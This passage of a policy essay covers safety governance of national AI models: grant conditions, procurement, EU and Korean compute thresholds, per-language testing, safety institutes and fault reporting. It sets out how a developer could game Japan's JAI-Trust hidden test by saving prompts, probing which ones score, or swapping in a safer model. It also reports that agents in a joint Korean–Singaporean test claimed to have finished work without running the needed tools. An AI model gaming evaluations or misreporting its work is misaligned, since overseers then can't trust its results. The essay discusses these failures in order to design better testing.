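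A broadcaster also employs many journalists, who disagree with one another on air, and anyone can listen to what it broadcasts. A model answers each user in private, and its makers may train it to express the same views to everyone. These differences make public rules and outside testing more important for a model than for a broadcaster, and they are a reason not to let a national model become the only one people can use.

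Knott's polling idea would fill an obvious gap in the Swiss approach and looks affordable. If five people each spent two minutes per prompt comparing answers to Apertus's 73,000 controversial prompts, the work would take about 12,000 hours and cost $365,000 at an assumed $30 an hour, or about 3% of the estimated computing cost of Apertus 70B. A project could instead have people judge 2,000 prompts for about $10,000 and use the results to see where Qwen's scores differ from public opinion.

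In Myanmar, though, a poll might well have shown majority support for the hatred of the Rohingya that spread on Facebook. The charter would therefore have to include some protections for minorities that polls could not override, just as constitutions protect basic rights from majority votes. Polling is better suited to questions of tone and emphasis, such as how much space an answer should give to each side of a referendum.

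## What can funders, public buyers and lawmakers require?

A charter protects developers from the government that pays them, but the government can also make useful demands. As a funder, customer or lawmaker, it can require safety work that the market doesn't reward, and it can ask for test results without dictating what a model says about a referendum. So far, governments have mostly used these powers to get bigger and more capable models.

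### Conditions on grants and chips

A funder has the most influence before it pays. It can reserve part of a grant for safety tuning, hold back the last payment until the model passes a test in every language the project promised, or set money aside for repairs after release. If a team breaks a condition, the funder can withhold the money without going to court.

India's January 2025 call for foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) came close to meeting some of these conditions. According to the text reprinted in Janmabhumi, a Malayalam-language newspaper, applicants had to commit to fairness, reducing bias and ethical AI guidelines, and they needed a plan for maintaining and evaluating the model. The government pays in stages as teams reach milestones and may later take a stake in the company, according to Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model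 Makers*. But the teams propose their own milestones, and none has to concern safety. The call reserves no money for safety and sets no minimum result in any language.

IndiaAI's *Information Webinar on Call for Proposals for India's Foundation AI Models*, the government's summary for applicants, lists the team, approach, timelines, uses, scalability and finances as criteria, but not ethics. Its omission from a webinar notice proves little, though applicants use such lists to decide what to emphasise.

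The Indian government's budget is a clearer sign of its priorities. A government answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), India's upper house, put the five-year allocation for "Safe & Trusted AI" at 20.46 crore rupees (about $2.4 million), or 0.2% of the programme's 10,371.92 crore. That money funds research on subjects such as bias and auditing tools, not the tuning of the national models. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports that more than 85% of about 1,100 crore rupees in computing subsidies had gone to Indian generative models, which is about 45 times the safety allocation. The developers may spend more on safety, but the government doesn't require them to.

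Takshashila also shows why a maintenance plan needs its own funding. The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for the programme in 2025–26, then reduced this to ₹800 crore. A team can hardly promise years of retesting when its sponsor can cut spending by 60% within a single year.

Singapore has put S$70 million into a programme for two national models, SEA-LION and MERaLiON. Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, lists its aims as innovation, research capability and talent. The safety standards come largely from the developers. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges* describes local benchmarks meant to set standards for performance and safety. AI Singapore is well qualified to write these benchmarks, but a funder that relied on them alone would be letting the developers assess their own models.

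European calls have more specific wording. A 2024 European Commission research call said that proposals should detail how they would test both foundation models and fine-tuned ones, for example by red-teaming. However, a team could satisfy this clause with a good plan, whatever the tests later found. The call also capped data collection and computing purchases at less than 10% of the budget each, so funders evidently can limit spending by activity, and a minimum for safety work would be no harder to administer.

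The EU's largest recent award went to a single project. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) offered up to 2.5% of the computing capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's shared supercomputers, for one year to applicants proposing a model equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters. The safety conditions for entry mostly relied on existing law. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* lists a commitment to comply with the EU AI Act. In June, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won with a plan for an open model in all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). The announcement gives figures for size and languages but no safety target.

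A European Commission funding topic for 2027 comes closer to reserving money for safety work, because it combines training a frontier model with research on safety methods such as automated testing. But the part on safety methods also covers reducing the computing power models need, and a team could put most of its effort into that.

How much of a budget to reserve for safety work depends on the project. South Korea expects to spend roughly $30 million per team on six months of chips. One percent of that would be about $300,000, more than enough for 10,000 locally written safety examples. For a team that adapts an existing model with $152,000 of computing, 1% would pay an annotator for about 84 hours. A fixed sum per language would suit small projects better. Either way, the funder should check what the team produced, since a team can easily relabel ordinary data cleaning as safety work.

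### Why a pass mark works differently from points

Suppose a funder awards up to 80 points for capability and 20 for safety, and two teams apply for the next round of chips.

| Team | Capability | Safety | Total | With a minimum of 12 for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 5 | 79 | Eliminated |
| B | 60 | 16 | 76 | Wins |

If only total points count, Team A wins because its lead in capability outweighs its poor safety score. A pass mark for safety would disqualify Team A, however high its capability score.

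The two systems also affect how a team spends its time. Suppose one more month of work would earn Team A either four capability points or three safety points. Under the points system, it should choose capability. Under the pass mark, it must gain seven more safety points before its capability counts. But a pass mark alone gives the team no reason to improve safety further once it reaches 12 points, so a funder should keep awarding safety points above the minimum.

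Funders already set pass-or-fail requirements for other things, as South Korea did for originality. MIRRI's *Evaluation Sheet* (2026), which Slovakia's investment ministry uses to screen bids for a European AI scheme, starts with "eliminatory" criteria, the first of which is whether a project could go beyond the state of the art. In the European Commission's *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024), a medical-scanner project can begin patient trials only after completing a pre-clinical phase. A funder could likewise make the public release of a model's weights conditional on completing an earlier stage.

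An average across languages can hide a failure in one of them, just as a total score can hide a failure on safety. If a model handles 98% of test prompts properly in English, 94% in the national language and 54% in a minority language, its average is 82%. The model would pass a rule that required an average of 80% but fail one that required 80% in each language.

A minimum score in every language requires large tests, however, or luck will decide too many results. Suppose a model truly handles 93% of prompts properly in each of 24 languages, and the pass mark is 90% on 200 prompts per language. The model has only about a 4% chance of failing in any one language, but roughly a two-in-three chance of failing in at least one of the 24. With 1,000 prompts per language, that second risk falls below 1%. With small tests, teams that cover more languages would be more likely to fail, so they would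 be tempted to drop the hardest ones from the official list, even though the model would still answer in them. To prevent this, the funder can name the languages in the grant.

The rule also needs a second minimum, for how often a model answers harmless requests, or a model could pass by refusing nearly everything. It should cover only harms that are widely agreed on, such as fraud and child sexual abuse, because a ministry that could fail a model for its answers about the ministry could use the rule for censorship.

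Getting a funder to enforce its own rule may be the hardest part. Jain and Thakur, who work on policy in the office of India's Principal Scientific Adviser, report that developers launched several Indian models at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. It would be awkward for a government hosting such a summit to announce that its best-known model had failed in Odia. An outside body should publish the result before the launch date, so that ministers can't quietly ignore it.

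### What a public buyer can demand

A government agency that buys an AI service can refuse delivery if the product fails a test and stop paying if the product gets worse. South Korea's Public Procurement Service is preparing criteria for such decisions. According to the OECD's *AI-Specific Evaluation Framework for Public Procurement in Korea*, they cover whether a model suits its purpose, how robust and transparent it is, and how the supplier manages risks over its lifetime. They will vary between purchasing schemes. One aim is to catch "AI-washed" products, ordinary software that a seller presents as AI.

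The criteria are still under development and won't bind agencies. The OECD's description doesn't mention results by language. A Korean labour office that answers migrant workers in Vietnamese or Nepali would need those results, even when buying a Korean model. The OECD also notes that contracting authorities have little capacity to evaluate AI, so much will depend on the experts they bring in.

MLex's *South Korea to increase public purchases of AI, other innovation goods* (2026) reports that the same agency wants to raise these purchases from 1.02 trillion won in 2024 to 2 trillion (about $1.35 billion) in 2028. Herald Business reports that the agency has exempted AI companies from showing past deliveries and has given them preference in bidding. This helps start-ups, which have no record to show, but it also removes one of the few signs of reliability that a non-expert buyer can check.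 The spending target also gives the agency a reason to approve doubtful products.

The Indian Navy has asked for safety work directly. iDEX's *Design and Development of Sovereign Multi-Modal Foundation Model*, a defence innovation challenge to build the navy its own model, includes guardrails, evaluation, red-teaming, and monitoring and management of the model over its lifetime. Because this work is in the scope, a supplier can't treat it as optional. But the navy will care most about errors and leaks among its own staff, and such a contract does little for a teenager using a public chatbot in Tamil.

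Civilian buyers in India have no comparable list, though Jain and Thakur suggest that standard benchmarks could help decide which models qualify for purchase. They name more than a dozen Indian tests and frameworks, most of which measure capability, such as translation, speech recognition or knowledge from state exams. The two that most clearly address harm cover bias towards 85 Indian identity groups and toxic combinations of images and text. An agency that wanted to set a minimum refusal rate for forgery requests in Marathi would first have to commission a test.

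Purchasing rules also miss models that developers give away. Chavez found that sovereign models are generally open. Somebody who downloads one signs no contract with the state. A ministry can still set terms for a company that runs an open model on its behalf, including tests in each language the service offers. Those terms protect the ministry's users and may lead the company to report faults to the model's makers, but they don't apply to a charity or school that runs its own copy.

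The Indian government may not need to buy models at all, because its 2025 call gives it a perpetual licence to use the models it funds for public purposes. This is sensible protection for taxpayers, but it means an agency can start using a model without the checks that normally come with a purchase. The government could fix this by applying the same tests to models it uses under licence as to models it buys.

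### Which national models the EU AI Act reaches

A law can reach developers who take no public money and never sell to the state. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to document how they built and tested a model, give other companies the information they need to build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

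Jain and Thakur note that models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk". The copyright policy and the training-data summary are still compulsory. The exemption spares volunteers and universities paperwork, and anyone can examine an open model directly. But people can't tell from the weights whether the developers tested refusals in Maltese.

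The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Above that threshold, the exemptions for openly licensed models no longer apply. The provider must test the model with adversarial prompts, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk if it judges the model capable or influential enough.

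Anyone can estimate which side of the line a model falls on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For the larger Apertus model, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴. That is 63% of the EU threshold. Crossing the threshold would have taken almost 24 trillion tokens.

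A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. The last two rows of the table show hypothetical models of the size that the EU's competition required.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Operations for 15 trillion tokens | Share of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 8 billion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7% |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% |
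| 400B, using every parameter | 400 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 360% |
| 400B mixture of experts | 40 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 36% |

The competition encouraged mixture-of-experts designs for their efficiency, so the winning model could fall on either side of the threshold. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* says that entrants had to align fully with the Act and release open weights. If the model stays below the threshold, these two conditions together require little safety work, because the Act does not require adversarial testing of such open models. A funder that wants these tests has to ask for them separately.

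Projects that adapt somebody else's model have even less to do. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Adapting Llama into SEA-LION's 70B model took about one-eightieth of the chip-hours used to train Apertus 70B. A European project that adapted Llama on that scale would usually have no duties as a model provider, even if its training removed half of the refusals that Meta had trained into the model.

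A compute threshold makes sense for dangers that grow with capability, such as help with designing weapons. It is a poor guide to whether a model will write a convincing rumour about a local minority, because even an 8B model can do that well. The Act's separate rules on high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants, apply to the finished system whatever model it contains, but an ordinary public chatbot is not usually a high-risk use.

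The Act has still had some influence on national projects. The Apertus team took the Act's transparency duties into account, although Switzerland is outside the EU. It published its training data and methods in enough detail for outsiders to count the team's 226 Charter examples.

### South Korea's higher threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and sets further duties for high-impact uses such as healthcare and lending. Developers of the most powerful models must also identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The government set the threshold for these developer duties at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's. A 70-billion-parameter model would have to be trained on about 238 trillion tokens to reach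 it, 16 times as many as Apertus used.

The law had little force in late 2026. The ministry had promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. That is less than 0.1% of what the ministry expects to spend on six months of chips for one national team. A company would worry more about its reputation or losing the ministry's support.

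The ministry that would investigate a national model's developers for breaking the law also chose those developers and paid for their chips. The European Commission is in a similar position, since the directorate that houses its AI enforcement office also runs funding calls for European models. An independent regulator would find it easier to fine a national champion, provided it had enough technical staff.

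Even a weak law can give safety staff an argument inside a company. *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Responsible AI Center at KT, a South Korean telecoms company, analysed the Basic Act while designing its tests. The team sorted harms into 11 categories, wrote Korean prompts for them, and measured both harmful answers and over-refusal. Several people judge each answer, and they evaluate it again if their agreement falls below a set level. KT also released a downloadable guard model.

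The Act can't be the only reason for KT's work on responsible AI, because KT published its first report on the subject in 2024, before the Act was in force. But a law could help with a problem the team describes. The team writes that companies often treat such work as "optional or secondary" and sometimes put it behind performance or deadlines.

### A duty to report safety results by language

Neither the EU nor the South Korean law requires developers to publish safety results for each language. A provider above the EU threshold could test its model thoroughly in English and lightly in Estonian without breaking any explicit rule about languages.

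The Digital Services Act has a more useful precedent, since its duty to report moderators by language revealed that X had only one for Polish. The duty doesn't oblige a platform to hire anybody, though, and for AI models, results would be more informative than headcounts. For each language it advertises, a developer could publish:

- the share of plain harmful requests that the model answered, and the share of similar harmless requests that it refused
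- the number of prompts, and whether native speakers wrote them or a program translated them
- who judged the answers, and whether they read the language
- the date and the version of the model

A developer would have to write "not tested" for any language in which it had done no tests. Apertus would probably have many such entries, because its post-training covers 149 languages, but a charity choosing a model for Romansh speakers would know whether it had been tested in Romansh.

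India's 2025 AI governance guidelines already suggest that companies publish transparency reports, which could include red-teaming results. Jain and Thakur stress that the guidelines aren't law. Adding a language column to the reports would cost the government nothing, and firms that comply would put pressure on those that don't.

Small public teams have good reason to dislike a new legal duty. A large company has lawyers and compliance staff, while a university project might have to take a researcher off the model to do the paperwork. If the penalties were severe, some teams would stop releasing models or drop their smallest languages. Their users would then turn to foreign models, which may never have been tested for safety in those languages either.

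The testing itself is affordable for a team with few languages. If a team writes 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in each language, at 15 minutes a prompt, and two speakers each spend 2 minutes on every answer, the work would take 152 hours per language, including 20% extra for training and breaks. At $18 an hour, that is about $2,700. Testing the EU's 24 official languages would cost about $66,000, and testing all 149 of Apertus's languages would cost about $408,000, or 3.4% of the estimated computing cost of its 70B model. Using existing prompts would cut the cost to about $580 per language.

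Allowing "not tested" as an answer removes most of the burden, because a team can comply without running any tests. Lawmakers could then require actual tests only from large companies, including foreign ones, which may have more users in a small language than the national model does. The Digital Services Act also sets duties by size, with the strictest starting at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Few national models have close to that many users, so their funders would have to require the tests, and could add the $2,700 per language to the grant.

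## Who can test the models independently and share the cost?

A team that spends $2,700 on testing its own model in Maltese still chooses the prompts, the judges and how much of the result to publish. An outside tester makes those choices instead and can reuse the prompts on other teams' models. Some governments have set up AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test AI models and develop testing methods. Nonprofits and companies also offer tests, but none of these testers has the power to delay a national model's release.

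### South Korea's institute and its one public report card

South Korea founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a laboratory under the Ministry of Science and ICT. In December 2025 the ministry published its first safety evaluation of a Korean model, Kanana Essence 1.5, from the internet company Kakao. Kanana scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025).

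The comparison doesn't prove much. Both foreign models dated from mid-2024, and Korean isn't among the eight languages that Meta's Llama 3.1 officially supports. Part of Kanana's score on any test in Korean would come from understanding the questions. In August 2026 Kakao compared two newer, smaller Kanana models with Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, and the Kanana models again came out ahead, Edaily reported. But this time Kakao ran the test itself, using AssurAI, a Korean safety benchmark it had helped build under a ministry project.

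The institute evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026 but released little beyond their names and the subjects of the tests, ZDNet Korea reported in June 2026. People in the industry suspected that it was reluctant to expose the gap between leading foreign models and Korean ones, including those in the national competition. The institute's director has since promised to publish as much as possible unless the company behind a model objects. Companies whose models did badly have a reason to object, so the published results could look better than the full set.

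The institute has helped test the competition's models. It worked with the National Information Society Agency on the safety questions for the first stage, and its study with Scale AI reported results by name for models from Upstage and LG. But no full safety report on any of the competing models is public, and a ministry that wanted one could ask for it.

Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) found that the institute had tested none of the 42 models before release. South Korea has no legal or institutional channel for such tests, and the ministry didn't say whether it would create one. In its defence, the ministry said that governments very rarely publish evaluations of commercial models. It counted two by Britain, both joint projects with the United States, and none by Japan, Singapore or the EU.

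In the United States, five companies let a government centre test their models before launch. In August 2026 the White House discussed giving government testers up to 30 days with the most capable closed models and leaving out models with open weights. The talks were about cyberattacks, and there may be reasons to leave out open models for that purpose. Doing the same for national models would be a mistake, because most of them have open weights. Nobody can recall open weights after release, so these models need testing beforehand more than closed ones do.

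South Korea could improve independent testing without a new law. The ministry supplies the competing teams with chips and could require them to hand over their weights a week or two before publication. Two speakers of a language can each read 400 answers in about two working days, so a basic test of refusals in that language needn't delay a release for long.

### One ministry, builder and tester

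The ministry that oversees the institute also picks the national teams, and it plans to give the three remaining teams more of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)* (안, 2026). A bad safety report on one of those teams would embarrass the officials who chose it. ETRI, the institute's parent body, has also been pretraining its own models.

The institute's mandate adds to the problem. Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* commits it both to evaluating risks and to helping Korean AI companies become more competitive and expand abroad. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Policy* lists a consulting service among its duties. If its staff advise a company on safety and later test that company's model, they are partly evaluating their own advice.

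None of this shows that the institute has softened a result. Public money pays for most independent testing, and a body close to the ministry may get access to unreleased models more easily. But the law gives the institute little protection if it annoys the ministry. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* explains that the act has the science minister "establish, designate, or operate" the institute. A fixed budget for several years and a duty to publish every result, whether or not the company agrees, would make it considerably more independent. Moving it to another ministry would also help, though it would then have to negotiate for the access it now gets more easily.

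### Japan's hidden questions

Japan's AI Safety Institute has mostly given developers tools to do their own testing. In September 2025 it released free, open-source software with 258 automatically marked questions and a 92-item checklist for people to fill in. The institute's *AI セーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書 (2025 年度版)* (2026) explains that the software sets no pass mark because acceptable risk depends on how people use a system. Developers are supposed to compare their own results before and after a change. Anyone can download the questions and train a model on them.

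A newer project aims to keep the questions secret. Japan AISI's *JAI-Trust* (2026) compares several ways to run a test. Publishing everything is transparent, but lets developers train on the test. Having developers upload their models makes comparison easy, but excludes companies that offer a model only over the internet. The project chose a system in which the developer's computer fetches the questions from a server:

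1. The developer runs a small program that connects its model to the server.
2. The server opens a session and sends one prompt at a time, waiting for each answer before it sends the next.
3. Some of the prompts are dummies that don't count, and the developer doesn't know which.
4. The server returns only a final score, with no marks for individual answers.

This makes cheating harder, but a patient developer could still cheat. The prompts still pass through the developer's machine, so the developer can save them all and train the model on the whole set, including the dummies. The developer could also work out which prompts count towards the score. For example, if it repeats the test, changes only the answer to prompt 17 from a refusal to a harmful reply, and the score drops, it knows that prompt 17 counts. Limiting the number of attempts, rounding the scores and replacing prompts regularly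 would prevent most of this.

The server also can't verify which model is answering, so a developer could connect a safer model or add a guard model that its public version will lack. For national projects with open weights, the tester can simply download the model and run it on its own machines. The developer then never sees the prompts, and the tester knows exactly which version it tested. JAI-Trust rejected uploading so that it could also cover closed models, but it could use both methods.

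In May 2026 JAI-Trust had only a prototype, which its team had tried on a small OpenAI model and a small Qwen model. The team had an initial cloud allowance of 300,000 yen (about $2,000), and one member wrote that the team was badly short of people. Some members have useful expertise from working at Docomo, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks, but these companies have their own AI products, so those members shouldn't see the final test questions.

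The team was also considering hiding model names when it compares results, to avoid promoting or damaging particular companies. Anonymous results would be enough for a developer that wants to know how its model compares with others, but a charity choosing a model for a public advice line couldn't use them.

### Testing across borders

An international network of AI safety institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Slides by Korea AISI describe a first joint test on Meta's Llama 3, using Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect testing software. The aim was to find good testing methods rather than to grade Llama.

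A larger exercise in 2025, led by Singapore's institute, comes closest to what small projects need. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts and used them to test two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both people and an AI judge assessed the answers. The safeguards and the AI judge's reliability both varied by language and type of harm.

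That comes to about 600 prompts per language, or 120 per type of harm on average. If a model fails 10% of 120 prompts, its true failure rate could easily be from 5% to 15%. That is precise enough to detect a language in which a model refuses far less often, but not to rank two decent models. The prompts were also translations, so they would have missed most of the local harms that Tasawong and colleagues had to commission writers to find.

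In June 2026 the Korean institute published detailed results of another joint test with Singapore, on AI agents that handle sensitive data. Agents that were good at their tasks still leaked information while following ordinary instructions, and some claimed to have finished work without running the necessary tools. ZDNet Korea said this was effectively the institute's first report with so much detail, but the report identified the models only by letters.

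Singapore's red-teaming challenge of late 2024 was better designed to draw on local knowledge. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence recruited more than 350 people from nine Asian countries, including 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology who met in Singapore. Participants tested SEA-LION, Claude, Llama and Cohere's Aya for stereotypes in English and regional languages, and could draw on prejudices they knew from home instead of a translated list. But the authority is also a partner in the programme that funds SEA-LION, so here too the state tested a model it had helped to build.

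MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium with many technology companies among its members, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate. It launched in English in December 2024 with 24,000 prompts, half of them hidden, covering 12 categories of harm. A French version followed in early 2025. The JAI-Trust team notes that developers can still see the hidden prompts, because in the official test MLCommons' server sends them to a model that the developer hosts.

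| Tester | Who it answers to | Languages | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | The ministry that funds the national models | Mainly Korean | Results for Kanana; little more than names for most of the 42 models |
| JAI-Trust | Japan's institute, with company employees on the team | Japanese | Perhaps scores without model names |
| International network | Member governments | Ten in the 2025 test | Joint reports |
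| MLCommons | Its members, many of them companies | English and French, with trials in others | Grades and half of the original prompts |

The network's membership leaves large gaps. Kenya is the only African member and Singapore the only one from Southeast Asia, so a project in Amharic or Lao has no national institute to represent it. The members' priorities are another concern. According to 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*, Britain coordinates the network's evaluation work and, in the Korean director's view, has the most advanced methods. But in 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on the most serious risks, such as threats to national security, and not deal with bias. South Korea's institute is also giving much of its attention to cyberattacks, weapons and agents that act on their own. These are reasonable subjects for a government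 to test, but they don't include problems such as a Burmese-language slur against a minority.

Private companies may provide some of the missing testing. The Singapore company AIDX has about 10,000 test cases, including some for cultural bias, and its founder argues that a safe model doesn't guarantee a safe service, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ② AI도 출시 전 '안전검사'…AIDX가 키우는 싱가포르 제3자 검증 생태계*. But its clients pay for the tests and decide what happens to the results.

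Artificial Analysis, whose capability index counted for 25 points in the South Korean competition, launched a safety index on 1 December 2026. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) says the index combines four public tests with a new jailbreak test, and measures whether models answer harmless requests as well as whether they refuse harmful ones. The ministry could add the index to the third stage with very little work, but it would need to ask for Korean prompts too. Otherwise, the teams would have a reason to improve their refusals in English.

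### What is worth sharing

Testing software is the easiest thing to share, since it works the same way in Khmer as in Korean. Moonshot, Inspect and Japan's software are all free. Prompts about drugs or fraud can be reused in other languages once someone has translated and checked them. Prompts about local issues are often of little use in other countries. *KT Unveils AI Safety Benchmark Reflecting Korean Culture* (Kim, 2026) reports that the telecoms company KT and Korea University released a Korean benchmark in June 2026. It covers *jeonse* fraud, in which landlords cheat tenants out of very large deposits, and the dispute with Japan over the Dokdo islands.

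Sharing makes the most sense among projects that cover the same language. Suppose three teams each have a Malay-language model. If each team writes its own 400 prompts and pays two Malay speakers $18 an hour to judge the answers, the three teams will spend about $8,200. If they share one set of prompts, they will spend about $3,900 and get results that anyone can compare, which is probably worth more than the saving.

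The same prompts can't be used for both training and testing. A sensible pool would share one part of its prompts with all members for safety tuning and leave the rest with a tester who builds no models. Otherwise the builders will be evaluating their own models, as Kakao did with *AssurAI* (Lim, Han and colleagues, 2025), which has Kakao employees among its authors.

A shared guard model, such as SEA-Guard for Southeast Asia, helps even projects that can't retrain their own models. But a phrase that gets past the guard will get past it in every project that uses it, so each project should still train refusals into its model.

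The harder problem is keeping the tests current after the grant ends, because slang changes, new rumours appear and old prompts leak into training data. The companies that advised Japan's institute asked public bodies to provide Japanese test data and to keep updating their guidelines, with clear version numbers and lists of changes. They had noticed that safety spending is hard to justify inside a company, because success means that accidents don't happen.

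The running costs of a regional pool would be modest. Assume that it covers eight languages, replaces a quarter of its 400 prompts per language each year, tests ten models in every language and employs two people at $60,000 each:

| Yearly cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| New prompts in eight languages | $4,300 |
| Judging ten models in eight languages | $46,100 |
| Two permanent staff | $120,000 |
| Total | $170,400 |

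Staff account for 70% of the total, and a two-year research grant doesn't pay for permanent staff. Several governments could each pay a yearly subscription, so that the pool would survive if one of them stopped paying. They would have to agree that no member can veto a result. Otherwise, the pool would have the Korean institute's problem with each of its eight members.

### The people who read the answers

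Projects could share a network of paid native speakers who test one model this month and another the next. This would be better than each project recruiting its own testers, because the testers would gain experience and small projects wouldn't have to compete for the same few Lao speakers. It might also give the testers steadier work.

The industry has a poor record on this kind of work. In 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI paid the outsourcing firm Sama $12.50 an hour for Kenyan workers to label descriptions of abuse and violence, and that the workers took home less than $2 an hour. A funder should therefore specify the tester's pay as well as the contractor's fee. The $18 an hour that Tasawong and colleagues paid is a reasonable starting point, though in some countries even a generous wage might not make up for having to work with such material.

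Reading such material can do lasting damage. In a lawsuit in Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder. Testing a language model involves much less exposure than moderating a social network. A speaker spends about 13 hours judging 400 answers to prompts, half of them harmless, whereas Facebook's reviewers often had to review 1,000 posts in a day. If two speakers judge each answer and ten speakers share the work of testing ten models a year, each reads for about 27 hours. With only two speakers, each would read for more than 130 hours. A network therefore needs several people per language to limit each person's exposure.

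The people best able to recognise hatred against a minority often belong to it. A Rohingya tester would catch insults that a Burmese student from Yangon might miss, but would also be reading insults aimed at their own people. Testers should be able to refuse whole subjects without losing pay, and they need counselling from someone who speaks their language. They may also need anonymity where the government sponsors the model, because a tester who reports that the model refuses to criticise the government is taking a risk.

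### Getting a report to someone who can fix the model

Users will find faults that nobody thought to test for. The Korean institute's director told 김 (2026), in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, that a state that wants an AI society must give people somewhere to take the new worries that such a society causes. Apertus has a public page for reporting bad answers. Facebook's experience in Myanmar suggests that such a page will achieve little unless someone who reads the language is required to reply and can reach the engineers.

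Suppose a teacher in Chiang Mai finds that a Thai model will write convincing posts claiming that sky lanterns never disturb aircraft. She reports it in Thai to a regional body, where a Thai speaker repeats the request on the current version of the model and on its base model. If only the Thai model complies, the national project has to fix it. If both comply, the base model's maker should hear about it too, because other projects have probably inherited the same fault.

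The developer then needs a deadline. Security researchers who find a hole in a program commonly give its maker 90 days before they publish, and many makers fix the hole because they know publication is coming. A similar deadline would suit most faults in language models, with a shorter one for anything that endangers someone immediately. The developer can fix the fault by adding new training examples or a rule for the guard, and the tester can add a variation of the request to the hidden test to check the next version.

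Publishing the details of a fault may teach people how to misuse the model. The regional body could publish the type of fault, the language and the date of the repair, but leave out the prompt that triggers the fault. That would still show which developers respond to reports.

Some reports will concern a model whose team no longer exists. Nobody can retrain it then, but people may keep using copies for years. The regional body could warn users and update a shared guard to catch the fault, which a project whose funding has ended can't do. This would only partly fix the problem, because some operators won't run the guard.

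### What global laboratories owe

If Google or OpenAI advertises a service in Swahili, it has chosen to enter that market and should test its refusals there, publish the results and accept complaints in Swahili. A leading model costs several hundred million dollars to build. Testing 149 languages costs an estimated $408,000, less than half of one percent of that, so a company of that size can't plausibly say the tests are too expensive.

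A company's duty is less clear for languages it doesn't advertise. A model can learn some Twi from the web even if the company never planned a Twi service. If the company had to guarantee safety in every such language, it might block most of them, and Twi speakers would lose a useful tool. A fairer minimum is for the company to say plainly that it hasn't tested the language and to act on serious reports about it.

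Companies that release base models have usually left responsibility for safety to the developers who adapt them. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 allows developers to extend the model beyond its eight supported languages but makes them responsible for safe use in the new ones. This is partly justified, because Meta can't test every adaptation. But Meta could publish its refusal rates by language, so that a project in Laos could judge how much work it was taking on. It could also share its harmful test prompts with testers who agree to keep them secret.

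South Korea has already obtained some of this help. In June 2026 OpenAI agreed to evaluate safety and false answers jointly with the Korean institute, using the institute's Korean data. Anthropic's agreement with the ministry, signed the next day, covers tests for misuse in a Korean context. Laos has a greater need for help but lacks the rich market and capable institute that South Korea could offer these companies. Payments from the companies into a regional pool would therefore do more good than a series of agreements with countries that can already test models themselves.
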